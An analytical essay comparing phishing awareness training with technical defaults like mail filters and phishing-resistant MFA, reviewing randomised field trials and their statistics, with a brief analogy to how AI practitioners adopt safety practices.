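# Security awareness training versus technical defaults: the evidence, and what it suggests for AI safety adoption

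## Phishing and the two ways of defending against it

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to give up credentials, run malicious software or take some other harmful action. Attackers usually use email, but also text messages and phone calls. The lure is the pretext used in a message, such as an expiring password or a changed holiday policy. *Phishing Guidance* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, distinguishes phishing for login credentials from phishing that delivers malware.

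Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) counted 2.4 billion phishing emails in June 2026, and credential theft was the main aim of the malicious ones it analysed. Microsoft saw another sharp rise at the end of September. These counts don't measure how much damage phishing does. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which data definitely reached someone unauthorised. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of them, through software vulnerabilities in 31%, and by abusing credentials in 13%, though an earlier phishing message may have supplied some of those credentials.

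Organisations defend against phishing by teaching staff to recognise the messages and by changing the systems staff use so that fewer messages arrive and a mistake does less damage. Many do some of both, and the argument is over which deserves more money and staff time.

### One attack in four steps

Consider an employee who gets an email accusing her of breaking the code of conduct and telling her to read the complaint by the end of the day. Attackers used a lure of this kind in a campaign that Microsoft described in *Breaking the code* (2026). Their emails had polished corporate layouts and even opened with assurances that they were authentic. In its simplest form, such an attack has four steps:

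1. The message reaches her inbox.
2. She clicks the link and types her username and password into a page that imitates her employer's login page.
3. The attacker enters the stolen password on the real login page.
4. Once inside, the attacker misuses the account, for instance by reading confidential mail or writing to the finance department in her name.

The attacker needs every step to succeed, so the number of accounts lost depends on the success rates at all of them multiplied together.

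A mail filter acts at step one. It checks incoming mail for signs such as known bad addresses, domains and attachment types, then moves suspect messages to the junk folder or blocks them. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that employees can still click on messages in the junk folder, while strict blocking will sometimes stop a genuine email.

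Warnings and training both act at step two. A warning, such as a browser's alert that a site is a known fake, appears while she is deciding. Training happened weeks or months earlier, so it helps only if she remembers it and thinks to apply it when she is busy.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) acts at step three by requiring something besides the password, such as a code, a phone prompt or a hardware key. It doesn't stop her from being fooled. Attackers have also adapted to it. In the code-of-conduct campaign, they relayed the victim's login to the genuine site as it happened and captured the token that keeps a user signed in. Ordinary codes and prompts do not prevent this. Phishing-resistant authentication is designed to prevent it by using a secret that is useless on a fake site and cannot pass through one.

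By step four, defenders can only limit the damage. An intruder can do little with an account that has few privileges, and a security team that hears about the problem early can reset the password.

The NCSC describes a case from a financial company with around 4,000 employees. The emails carried malware, so MFA played no part, but the defences were layered in the same way. Attackers sent 1,800 emails posing as urgent invoices, and the filter stopped 1,750. Employees clicked on 14 of the 50 that got through. In 13 of those cases the malware failed because the device was up to date, and the company cleaned the one infected machine within hours. Employees also reported 25 of the messages, some after clicking, and those reports were the first sign that anything had got past the filter. The NCSC chose the case to illustrate good practice, so its proportions may not be typical. Still, only one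 of the 14 clicks led to an infection, which a count of clicks alone would not have shown.

### What employees see in training

Annual awareness training is a compulsory security course that staff take every year. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a large randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The HR system there assigns the course to new staff when they join and again a year after they complete it. Employees watch some videos and answer quiz questions about threats such as phishing.

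Embedded training begins with a simulated phishing campaign, in which an organisation sends harmless imitation phishing messages to its own staff. An employee who clicks lands on a page that says the message was a test and explains what to look for. Some pages are plain text, while others ask questions about an example email. The employee can usually close the page straight away. Employees who don't click get no lesson and may never learn there was a test.

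The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run both the annual course and monthly simulations, according to Ho and colleagues, so a nurse or hospital accountant may well go through both.

Phishing simulations can also cause problems. SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test* (2026) describes a test email that offered staff at Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services an extra paid day off. Anyone who pressed the button to claim it got a "fail" mark. The nurses' union pointed out that its members were already struggling to get time off, and the interim chief executive conceded that the exercise had "missed a mark".

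### Clicks, reports and compromised accounts

Phishing simulations measure two rates. The failure rate is the share of recipients who take the unsafe action that the simulation counts, usually clicking the link. The reporting rate is the share who tell the security team about the message. One rate can't be calculated from the other, because many people do neither and some do both. According to ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised*, Verizon's 2024 data show that roughly 20% of users in simulations reported the message, as did 11% of those who clicked.

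Neither rate measures how many accounts are compromised. Someone who clicks may grow suspicious of the login page and leave, and MFA may still protect someone who enters a password. Security teams also typically set the mail filter to let simulated messages through, as UC San Diego Health did, so a simulation skips step one and tests step two. For these reasons, the failure rate overstates the danger. A high reporting rate, on the other hand, can be falsely reassuring, because an attacker may need only one employee's password, however many colleagues report the email.

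Some in the industry want to measure more than clicks. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that argues for also tracking leaked credentials and reports. That would be an improvement, though a typed password does not always mean a compromised account. The NCSC worries that organisations that seem to prize an absence of reported problems give their staff a reason to keep quiet.

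### How to read a trial of training

A company can't reliably tell whether training lowers its failure rate by training everyone and comparing this year's clicks with last year's, because this year's lure might be easier to spot. In the UC San Diego Health trial, the share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% across ten lures.

A better plan is to choose 1,000 employees at random to train, leave the other 1,000 untrained as a control group, and send everyone the same message. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the training, including traits that nobody has measured. If the company asked for volunteers instead, the cautious people might sign up, and the company would mistake their caution for an effect of the training.

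Suppose 100 of 1,000 untrained employees click, and 80 of 1,000 trained ones. The failure rates are 10% and 8%, an absolute difference of two percentage points. The relative reduction is 20%, because two is a fifth of ten.

Researchers often report an odds ratio as well. The odds of clicking are the number of people who click divided by the number who don't:

- Trained group: 80 / 920 ≈ 0.087
- Control group: 100 / 900 ≈ 0.111
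- Odds ratio: 0.087 / 0.111 ≈ 0.78

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 means the trained group had lower odds of clicking. Here the odds fall by 22%, which is close to the 20% fall in the rate only because clicking is fairly uncommon. If the rates had been 50% and 40%, the relative reduction would still be 20%, but the odds ratio would be 0.67.

These figures all describe the same 20 fewer clicks per thousand employees, but some sound much more impressive than others. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) relays a finding by KnowBe4, a company that sells training, that organisations in Africa can cut their susceptibility to phishing by 79% after a year of training. The underlying report covers 42 million simulations worldwide. But 79% is a relative figure, and it would be about the same for a fall from 33% to 7% as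 for a fall from 5% to 1%. Comparing organisations before and after training, at any scale, also cannot separate the effect of what people learned from the effect of a change in the lures.

### Available, on by default, mandatory

"The company has MFA" can mean several things. MFA may be available but off until an employee finds the setting and switches it on. It may be on by default, so that it covers everyone who doesn't opt out. Or it may be mandatory, so that nobody can switch it off. *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly one in four security professionals said that their MFA was optional. At those companies, an attacker with a stolen password can still log in to the account of anyone who isn't using MFA.

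Whether a protection is mandatory is separate from whether it needs a decision from the user, though people often confuse the two. A filter that blocks a message on the server requires no decision from the employee, who never learns that the message existed. Mandatory MFA by phone prompt still requires one, because she has to judge whether the login request on her screen is her own, and she can get that wrong. Annual training is compulsory in many organisations, but any protection it gives depends entirely on what the employee later notices.

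Defaults spare employees security decisions, but they still depend on administrators. The NCSC tells organisations to make sure that mail filtering is "switched on by default" for all their users, which lets an administrator decide once for thousands of employees. But administrators are busy too, and Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or poorly secured MFA on their cloud accounts. Exceptions can also weaken defaults. Microsoft's account of the third quarter of 2026 mentions malicious messages that spoofed familiar business services and exposed the risks of security overrides, which let mail past the usual checks.

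### Two expectations

People who put training first argue that no filter catches everything, so employees need to be prepared for the messages that get through. Embedded training, which gives feedback when an employee clicks on a simulated phishing email, rests on the reasonable theory that people learn well when they make a real decision and get feedback at once. Ho and colleagues, who are sceptical about training as organisations now run it, cite a series of laboratory studies in which it did help participants to identify phishing. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agency Wants Fresh Approach to Combat Phishing* expected technical measures to provide much of the defence but still thought training worthwhile, partly because staff can flag suspicious emails and spot attacks on their personal accounts.

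The opposing view is that attention is scarce and security should not depend on it. The NCSC observes that employees who examined every email carefully would have no time left for their jobs, and that clicking links is part of those jobs. People click because they are busy or stressed, and threatening to punish them doesn't change that. Attackers, meanwhile, can keep sending messages until someone makes a mistake. If this is right, more training will not help much, because people mostly fail for lack of time rather than knowledge, and the money should go to systems that stay secure when someone makes a mistake. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys (login keys that replace the password) among the best safeguards against attack. Microsoft sells security products, so it has an interest in promoting this view, much as KnowBe4 has an interest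 in promoting the other.

Few people hold either view without qualification. The NCSC thinks organisations overdo phishing training, but it still makes helping users spot and report phishing one of its four layers of defence. The two camps disagree about how much training helps, which a trial can test. If people can learn to spot phishing and use that skill at work, a trained group should click much less than a control group, and the difference should last for months. If attention is the constraint, even well-made training should barely reduce the failure rate, while protections that require nothing from the user should work about as well for distracted employees as for careful ones.

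A similar question arises for AI practitioners, the people who build, adapt or deploy AI systems as part of their work. Courses and guidelines can teach them protective practices, such as testing a model for harmful behaviour before release, or their tools can apply those practices by default. Researchers have far less evidence about which approach leads more practitioners to adopt these practices than they have about phishing.

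## Field trials of phishing training

Companies that sell phishing training report that it works extremely well. KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) puts the global average failure rate at 33.2% before training and 4.2% after a year, a relative fall of 87%. Davison reports that the rate in Africa fell from 35.9% before training to 21.1% after 90 days and 7.4% after a year, a relative fall of 79%. Large randomised trials have not found reductions this large. In the largest, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than untrained ones, and in another it was higher among trained employees.

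Both sets of figures can be accurate, because they come from different comparisons. According to KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025), the company sends staff a simulated phishing message before any of its training, trains them, and then tests them again. This compares an organisation with its own past, whereas the trials compare trained employees with untrained colleagues.

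### PhishGuru and its predecessors

Organisations have been sending their own people fake phishing emails for more than twenty years. *Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014) describes two early exercises. In 2004, more than 500 cadets at the US Military Academy received a fake phishing email, and 80% clicked the link. A year later, New York State sent one to nearly 10,000 employees, of whom 17% clicked and 15% began to enter personal information. When the state tested the same group two months later, 14% clicked but only 8% entered anything. The drop may reflect learning, but the state had no untrained group for comparison.

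Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues turned such exercises into PhishGuru, the teaching method from which today's embedded training developed. In a 2007 study, they found that a lesson delivered right after the mistake worked better than standard security notices, and that a comic strip worked better than plain text. But the participants were students recruited through flyers, who role-played what they would do if the message arrived in their own inbox. Later PhishGuru research followed people for 28 days. Ho and colleagues point out that one early evaluation in a real organisation tracked failure rates over time without a true control group.

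The PhishGuru studies are decent evidence that people can learn to recognise phishing when they sit down to learn it. They don't show whether an accountant with eighty unread emails will do the same.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

The main problem is that click rates depend on the message, as the control group at UC San Diego Health shows. These employees got no embedded training during the trial. 31.0% of them clicked on a message about a changed vacation policy, but only 1.6% clicked on one telling them to reset a suspended Outlook account. If a company used the vacation message as its baseline test and the Outlook message a year later, its failure rate would fall by 95% even if nobody had learned anything.

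Choosing lures on the same theme would not fix this. Two of the hospital's messages concerned staff benefits, and 7.6% of all recipients fell for one while 30.8% fell for the other. Tailoring also makes a difference. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 7,700 participants in which a language model wrote messages using personal details from web searches. The personalised messages had almost three times the click rate of generic ones.

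KnowBe4 averages results across 42 million simulations, which cancels out random differences between lures but not systematic ones. For instance, customers might tend to choose one sort of message for the baseline and another sort later. Organisations that keep a programme going for a full year may also differ from those that drop it. In the title of its press release, KnowBe4 announced a 79% global fall, but the global rates in the text work out to a fall of 87%.

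*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing message had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% over the last three months of the year.

The researchers credit the training with halving the rate, but they had no control group, and there are other candidates:

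- Their 31 messages varied enormously, catching between 0% and 36% of recipients.
- The August low came during a compulsory holiday period, when many employees were not reading their email.
- During hiring rounds, new recruits made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, so the rate also moved with recruitment.

Tóth and colleagues also found that about 70% of the employees who failed once never failed again. Most people who click once in a year would not have clicked twice anyway, so this is not the 70% reduction in the chance of a repeat that they present it as. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) found that 69% of the employees who clicked once never clicked again, even though half the participants got no training and the other half did slightly worse with it.

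A control group deals with all of these problems at once, because easier lures and August holidays affect trained and untrained employees alike.

### Lessons after a click

Caputo and colleagues tested whether the PhishGuru results would hold for employees at work. They sampled 1,500 of the 6,000 staff at an organisation in Washington, DC, and 1,359 remained in the final analysis. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of four versions of a training page. Each version described either a harm avoided or a risk taken, affecting either the reader or co-workers. People in the control group who clicked learned only that they had fallen for a phishing message.

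The first message, in February 2011, appeared to come from the timecard system, and 60% of recipients clicked. When the researchers sent another message three months later, 34% of the trained employees who had clicked the first time clicked again, compared with 36% of the controls. The difference was not statistically significant. None of the four framings helped.

Over the same three months, the click rate among all participants fell from 60% to 32%. Without a control group, the organisation could have credited training with nearly halving its failure rate. The researchers attribute the fall to the second email, which appeared to come from outside the organisation. They had tried to make the emails equally convincing by choosing three with identical average scores after 50 employees rated candidates from "extremely fake" to "extremely real". But the timecard email was much harder to spot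 than they expected, so they had to write and test new messages for the later rounds.

The trial was small enough that it could have missed a moderately useful effect. Only 173 controls had clicked the first message, so the comparison has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. The participants also knew that they were in a security study, though not what it was about. Because the controls were told that they had been phished, the trial tested the advice on the page rather than the effect of being caught.

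Lain and colleagues ran a much larger trial at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing messages to each of 14,733 employees, at random intervals. The researchers randomly assigned these employees to twelve groups that combined training or no training with different email warnings and feedback on reported emails. Employees in the training groups who took a dangerous action, such as submitting a password or enabling macros in an attachment, landed on a page that explained the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes.

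Each half received about 59,000 messages. The trained half clicked 3,593 times (roughly 6.1%) and the untrained half 3,087 times (roughly 5.2%). The trained half also took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 for the untrained half, a larger relative difference than for clicks.

Employees see the page only after a failure, so it can't have caused anyone's first failure, and repeat failures are the better test. The trained half did worse on this test too, with 801 employees clicking on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the untrained half. With groups of this size, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

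The researchers suspect that the lesson made people more likely to click because it gave some of them a false sense of security. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is more a hypothesis than a finding. The training was also voluntary, and nobody checked whether employees read the page. The result therefore applies to showing people a training page, which is what most companies do, and provides little evidence about what would happen if they studied it.

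### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho and colleagues compared several kinds of lesson, with more employees. Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health sent a simulated message in each of eight months to a workforce that came to 19,789 people after the researchers had removed inactive accounts. Each employee stayed in one of five groups of about 3,950:

- Controls who clicked saw an ordinary "page not found" error.
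- A second group saw a static page of general tips.
- A third worked through a question-and-answer exercise about an example email.
- The remaining two groups got versions of the static page and the exercise that the hospital had adapted to the email they had just fallen for.

Different subsets of every group received the lures in different orders, so that an easy month could not flatter one kind of training.

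Averaged over the ten lures, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group, where it was just under 14%. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the researchers estimated an odds ratio for failure of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The whole interval is below 1, so training probably helped a little.

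That is a 9.5% fall in the odds of failing. Starting from the control group's average, it converts into a change in the failure rate as follows:

- Control group: a failure rate of 13.8% is odds of 0.138 / 0.862 ≈ 0.160.
- Trained groups: 0.160 × 0.905 ≈ 0.145.
- Converted back: 0.145 / 1.145 ≈ 12.7%, or a little over one point lower.

The odds ratio and the 1.7 points don't match exactly, although Ho and colleagues treat them as two expressions of the same result. The 1.7-point figure is a raw average, while the odds ratio comes from an adjusted model that leaves out the first month, when nobody had yet seen a lesson. By either measure, training prevented one or two clicks for every hundred simulated messages.

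The benefit also varied by message. On a message about a compromised login account, 3.4% of controls failed, compared with about 1% of trained employees. On the vacation message, the most dangerous of the ten, 30% to 32% failed in every group. No type of lesson was consistently best. Fewer than one in ten employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth, so an attacker who kept trying would eventually have got most of the staff to click.

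More encouragingly, employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who were offered one and didn't finish it. But employees chose whether to finish, so those who did may have been more conscientious. Ho and colleagues argue against that explanation because finishing a static page brought no such benefit. This is reasonable, but an exercise that takes effort may attract a different sort of person from a page that takes a few seconds. Each additional static lesson completed went with 18.5% higher odds of failure, though this may not be cause and effect either, since only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several lessons.

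The trial was also limited to one hospital system and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. The error page may have alerted some employees in the control group that something was wrong. The most important limit for interpreting the 1.7 points is that the figure is an average over everyone in the trained groups, including employees who never failed and so never saw a lesson. The effect on those who did see one could be larger, but the average over the whole workforce is the relevant number for an organisation deciding whether to buy the programme.

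### Whether the lesson or the reminder does the work

A training page gives an employee advice, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and may make them afraid of being caught again. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects. Over six weeks in 2021, a Swiss company with around 60,000 employees sent 4,554 of them three simulated phishing messages each. The researchers counted a test as failed only if the employee submitted credentials.

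The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Some saw a training page immediately after failing, some got an email the next morning directing them to it, and some got no training. Within each of these arrangements, a third of the employees could win a box of chocolates for reporting phishing, a third faced a deterrent, and a third had neither. The deterrent was an email sent the morning after a failure and copied to the employee's manager. It warned that another failure would mean compulsory training, but contained no lesson. Employees in the control group were not told that they had failed.

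The main comparison covers only the people who failed at least once:

| After a failed test | People | Clicked on all three messages | Submitted credentials on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Immediate training page | 151 | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Training the next day | 146 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Deterrent email, no training | 136 | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| Immediate page and deterrent email | 143 | 5.6% | 0.7% |

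The immediate training page made no significant difference to clicks, but it reduced repeated submission of credentials. The deterrent email reduced both. It was as good as the training page at preventing credential submission and better at preventing clicks. Adding the page to the email brought no significant further gain. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder and that the content of the lesson adds little. The chocolates had no measurable effect.

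This idea is important, but the evidence for it is thin, since the fall from 7.9% to 0.7% is the difference between ten people and one. Besides reminding employees, the deterrent involved their managers and threatened extra work, and the trial had no group that received a neutral reminder for comparison. The researchers tested compulsory training only on employees who had already failed twice, and found no significant benefit. Six weeks is too short to show whether any effect lasts.

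Some support comes from a different kind of training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2017 experiment in which Jensen and colleagues taught some participants the usual rules for spotting phishing and trained others in mindfulness, which is about attention. Ten days later, a simulated message asked for their university credentials. In the mindfulness group 7.5% responded, against 13.4% in the group that had learned more rules. The mindfulness group also did better than people with no training. The effect is much larger than the one Ho and colleagues found, but it was measured over ten days, with a single message.

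### Courses taken in advance

Annual awareness training might do better than embedded training because it reaches everyone, not only people who fail a simulated phishing test. UC San Diego Health already required the annual course, so Ho and colleagues could not compare employees who had taken it with employees who never had. Instead, they compared employees by how recently they had taken it, since employees take it at different times of year. Earlier research suggests that what people learn in such courses fades within months. If the course helps, employees who took it last month should fail less often than those who took it eleven months ago.

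Employees who had taken the course recently did no better than those who had taken it longer ago. For each additional 30 days since the course, the odds of failing were multiplied by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), so if anything, people did very slightly better as time passed. Employees who were overdue for the course, having last taken it more than a year earlier, failed about as often as those who had just finished. The material came from KnowBe4, whose own figures show large improvements, but those figures describe continuous programmes with regular simulations, not a yearly course alone.

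This reasoning has a gap, because a course whose benefit never faded would produce the same flat line as a course with no benefit. Permanent benefit seems less likely, given how quickly people forget such material in other studies, but only a comparison with people who hadn't taken the course could show which explanation is right.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) worked with an American financial technology firm that randomly assigned employees to a lecture-style video course with a quiz, the same course plus interactive exercises, or a control group that was trained after the study. Each employee received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training. The analysis covers the 12,511 people who completed the process, about 89% of those recruited. Dropout was similar in each group.

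Training made no significant difference. The click rate was 9.8% among controls, 10.6% among those who took only the course and 10.4% among those who also did the interactive exercises. The exercises did not significantly improve on the lectures either, which fits poorly with the promising result for completed exercises at UC San Diego Health.

### How hard the message is to spot

Rozema and Davis also tried to measure how difficult the lures were, using the Phish Scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A rater scores each message on the number of cues that could give it away, such as a suspicious link or a spelling mistake, and on premise alignment, meaning how well the story fits the recipient's work. A message is harder to detect when it has fewer cues and its story fits better.

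Security staff at the firm rated 19 messages in this way. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy ones, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The click rate was more than twice as high for hard messages as for easy ones, while training had no detectable effect on it. Rozema and Davis observe that an organisation can meet a click-rate target by sending easier tests.

The scale is useful but coarse. At UC San Diego Health, the gap between the weakest and strongest lures was far wider than the gap between the easy and hard categories here. Applying it also requires judgement. Rozema and Davis list an email about American Express charges as easy and one about a restricted mobile device as medium, though both have 16 cues and identical scores on the two dimensions.

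Rozema and Davis report no significant interaction between training and lure difficulty for clicks, but their p-value of 0.014 is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. Training's effect was nine to ten percentage points more favourable on hard lures than on easy ones. Part of that difference arose because trained employees appeared to click more on the easy emails, which is hard to explain. Probably fewer than 200 controls received hard lures, so the pattern should be tested in another trial before anyone relies on it.

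### What 462 controls cannot rule out

The firm needed most employees to complete their annual training on time, so it allowed a control group of only 462 people, compared with more than 12,000 in the trained groups. This limits what the trial can show, even though it was large overall.

Suppose that the true failure rate without training is 10%. A random sample of 462 people will not hit that figure exactly. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the miss, is:

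√(0.10 × 0.90 / 462) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2.7 points either way. The trained groups are so large that their uncertainty adds little, bringing the margin on the difference to about 2.8 points.

Trained employees in this trial clicked 0.7 points more often than controls, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 3.5. That range includes the 1.7-point reduction that Ho and colleagues found at UC San Diego Health, so the trial does not contradict that small benefit or show that training does nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.7-point effect with one message per person, Rozema and Davis would have needed roughly 4,500 people in each of two equal groups.

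But the trial does rule out a large effect. If training reduced clicking by 79% or 87%, the rate among trained employees would have been around 2%, and even a control group of 462 would have been more than enough to detect the difference.

### Where the trials agree and disagree

| Trial | Employees | What controls got | Time from lesson to next test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
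| Caputo and colleagues (2014) | 1,359 | A notice that they had been phished | 3 to 4 months | 34% of trained clickers clicked again, 36% of controls | Only 173 controls in the key comparison |
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | 14,733 | No training page | About 2 months on average | 3,593 clicks with training, 3,087 without | Voluntary lesson, one company |
| Lain and colleagues (2024) | 4,554 | No notice or lesson | 2 weeks or more | No difference in clicks; fewer repeat submissions of credentials; no better than a deterrent email | Very few repeat failures |
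| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 19,789 | An error page | About 1 month | 1.7 points fewer failures; odds ratio 0.905 | One hospital system, clicks only |
| Rozema and Davis (2025) | 12,511 | Training after the study | Up to 3 months | 10.5% of trained employees clicked, 9.8% of controls | Only 462 controls |

None of the five trials showed a reduction in click rates across a whole workforce close to those the vendors report. Where researchers compared lures, the choice of lure affected the click rate far more than training did.

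The five trials differ on whether the small remaining effect is good, bad or zero, and the timing of the tests may be part of the reason. The clearest benefits appeared when the next test came within weeks, in the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues and at UC San Diego Health. With gaps of two months or more, the benefit disappeared or reversed. Lain and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it fits the idea that training works mainly as a reminder that wears off. A reminder effect would also help explain why Caputo and colleagues found no effect, since their controls got a reminder too. But five trials that differ in industry, lures and type of lesson can't establish this pattern.

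Vendors can fairly reply that the employees in these trials mostly worked for organisations that already taught them about phishing, so the researchers measured what more training adds for people who know the basics. A first lesson may help more than later ones. KnowBe4 measures its baseline before its own training begins, so some of the improvement it reports could be a real effect of that first exposure. To find out how much, a vendor would need to leave some of a new customer's employees untrained for a few months and send everyone the same messages.

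## Why training changes so little, and what it does achieve

Embedded training works only if several things happen in turn. An employee has to click on a simulated phishing message, because only people who click get the lesson. She has to read the lesson and learn something new from it. Weeks later, when a real phishing message arrives among forty ordinary emails, she has to remember the lesson and think to use it. The main results of the field trials compare the start of this process with the end, and the average effect is small. Ho et al. and Lain et al. also collected data on the steps in between, and some employees fail to complete each one.

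### Few employees see the lesson and fewer read it

In a typical month at UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing message, so the other 90% got no lesson. Many of that 90% clicked in other months, so they needed the lesson too. Over the whole trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once, but fewer than half of those clicked again, and only 3.5% of all employees clicked four times or more. Hundreds of people avoided seven messages and then clicked on the eighth. Embedded training teaches employees only after they click, and those who haven't clicked may not have received a message that would fool them.

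Most of the people who did click left the page almost immediately:

| Lesson | Closed after 0 seconds | Median time on page | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static page, general tips | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Static page, adapted to the email | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Interactive exercise, general | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Interactive exercise, adapted to the email | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

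Browser add-ons that block scripts may account for some of the zeros. But completion counts can overstate engagement with the static pages, where an employee only had to press a button at the bottom. Over eight months, the four trained groups opened 15,332 lessons and completed 24% of them. That is about 3,700 completed lessons among some 15,800 employees, or fewer than one for every four. By contrast, participants in one of the laboratory studies that made training look promising spent 15 minutes on it.

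Ho and colleagues think the reason is probably that people treat security as secondary to whatever they are trying to get done. Boredom with repeated lessons seems less likely, because employees completed 23% of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24% of later ones.

The evidence on making people finish the lesson is discouraging. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2019 study at a healthcare organisation that sent 20 simulated messages to more than 5,400 employees. After the fifteenth, anyone who had clicked on at least five had to take a training course. The course made no substantial difference, and these employees went on clicking more than their colleagues. They had already been clicking more before the course, so the comparison could hide a modest improvement. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had spent more total time on lessons were no less likely to fail later tests.

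### Knowing the rules and noticing the message

Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 employees after their six-week trial, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests. Almost all of those 20 remembered the training page, but hardly any had read it. Some had no time, and others closed it as soon as they realised the message was a test, because they felt they now knew what they needed to. The few who did read it found only rules they already knew, although they had fallen for all three messages. One employee described the habit of clicking links in emails as "ah, mail? Ah, link? That's just my way of working".

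Lain and colleagues' main result was that a warning email with no teaching in it worked as well as the training page. Their explanation is that employees mostly fail for lack of attention, so a reminder might help but a lesson can't add much. The interviewees also said that the periodic reminder was the most useful part of the exercise, though they were volunteers from about 200 people invited, and people's accounts of why they clicked are not always reliable. Still, the explanation fits the zero-second sessions at UC San Diego Health, since an employee needs only a moment to realize she has been fooled.

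A rough calculation from the UC San Diego Health figures also suggests that completed exercises don't explain the whole benefit of training. Suppose completing an interactive exercise caused the 19% lower odds of failing associated with it. The two interactive groups contained about 7,900 people and completed roughly 1,500 exercises, so at most a fifth of them finished one. A 19% reduction for a fifth of the group averages out at about 4%, but the trained groups had 9.5% lower odds of failing than the controls. The true contribution of completed exercises could be higher than 4%, because people who finish one have all clicked at least once and so probably account for more than a fifth of later failures, but it is probably not as high as 9.5%. Some of the benefit may come from finding out that one has clicked on a phishing message.

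Lain and colleagues suggest that organisations replace surprise tests with announced drills, much as fire drills became scheduled events. The email would be labelled as a phishing exercise and would ask the employee to report it. This would still remind employees about phishing without deceiving them. The idea is sensible, but their trial did not test it.

### When training reassures people

A training page can also mislead employees. In the questionnaire after the 2021 trial, 40% of those who remembered the page chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails, and slightly more said the page made them feel safe.

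The interviews by Lain and colleagues help to explain these answers. Some employees thought the message had been a real attack and the page belonged to a system that had blocked it. One employee, who had fallen for two of the three tests, was confident of never having received real phishing at work. Another opened two of the emails despite being certain they were bad. Clicking in a simulation is harmless, so an employee who clicks several times with no consequences may reasonably conclude that clicking at work is safe. But nobody has shown that the employees who felt reassured were the ones who clicked more.

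### Does one click lead to another?

*Breaking Bad Email Habits*, by Hydari and colleagues, looked for a lasting effect of this kind in the records of a large research university. The university sent its staff 17 simulated phishing messages between June 2016 and February 2020, and anyone who clicked saw a training page. The records cover 19,341 employees, who received an average of ten messages each. Of the employees who clicked on one message, 20% also clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9% of those who didn't click.

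It is tempting to conclude that clicking, or the lesson that follows it, makes people twice as likely to click again. But the same gap can appear when a click changes nobody. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 employees are careless and click on 30% of all messages, while the other 800 click on 5%:

- First message: 60 careless employees and 40 careful ones click, 100 people in all.
- Second message, among those 100: 60 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.05 = 20 clicks, a rate of 20%.
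- Second message, among the other 900: 140 × 0.30 + 760 × 0.05 = 80 clicks, a rate of 8.9%.

These invented numbers match the university's almost exactly, even though nobody's behaviour changes in this example. People who click once are simply more likely to be careless.

To find out how much of the real gap had this explanation, Hydari and colleagues estimated the effect of one click on the chance of clicking next time, with different adjustments:

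| What the model adjusts for | Estimated effect of one click on the next |
|---|---|
| Neither history nor stable differences | +11.6 points |
| The employee's history of clicks and reports | +9.8 points |
| Stable differences between employees | +1.4 points |
| Both | +7.1 points |

Earlier clicks, and the lessons that came with them, affect both who clicks now and who clicks later. The adjustment for history corrects for this by giving more weight to clicks that the employee's record made unlikely. The adjustment for stable differences uses information such as the employee's department and whether she clicked on the first message she received.

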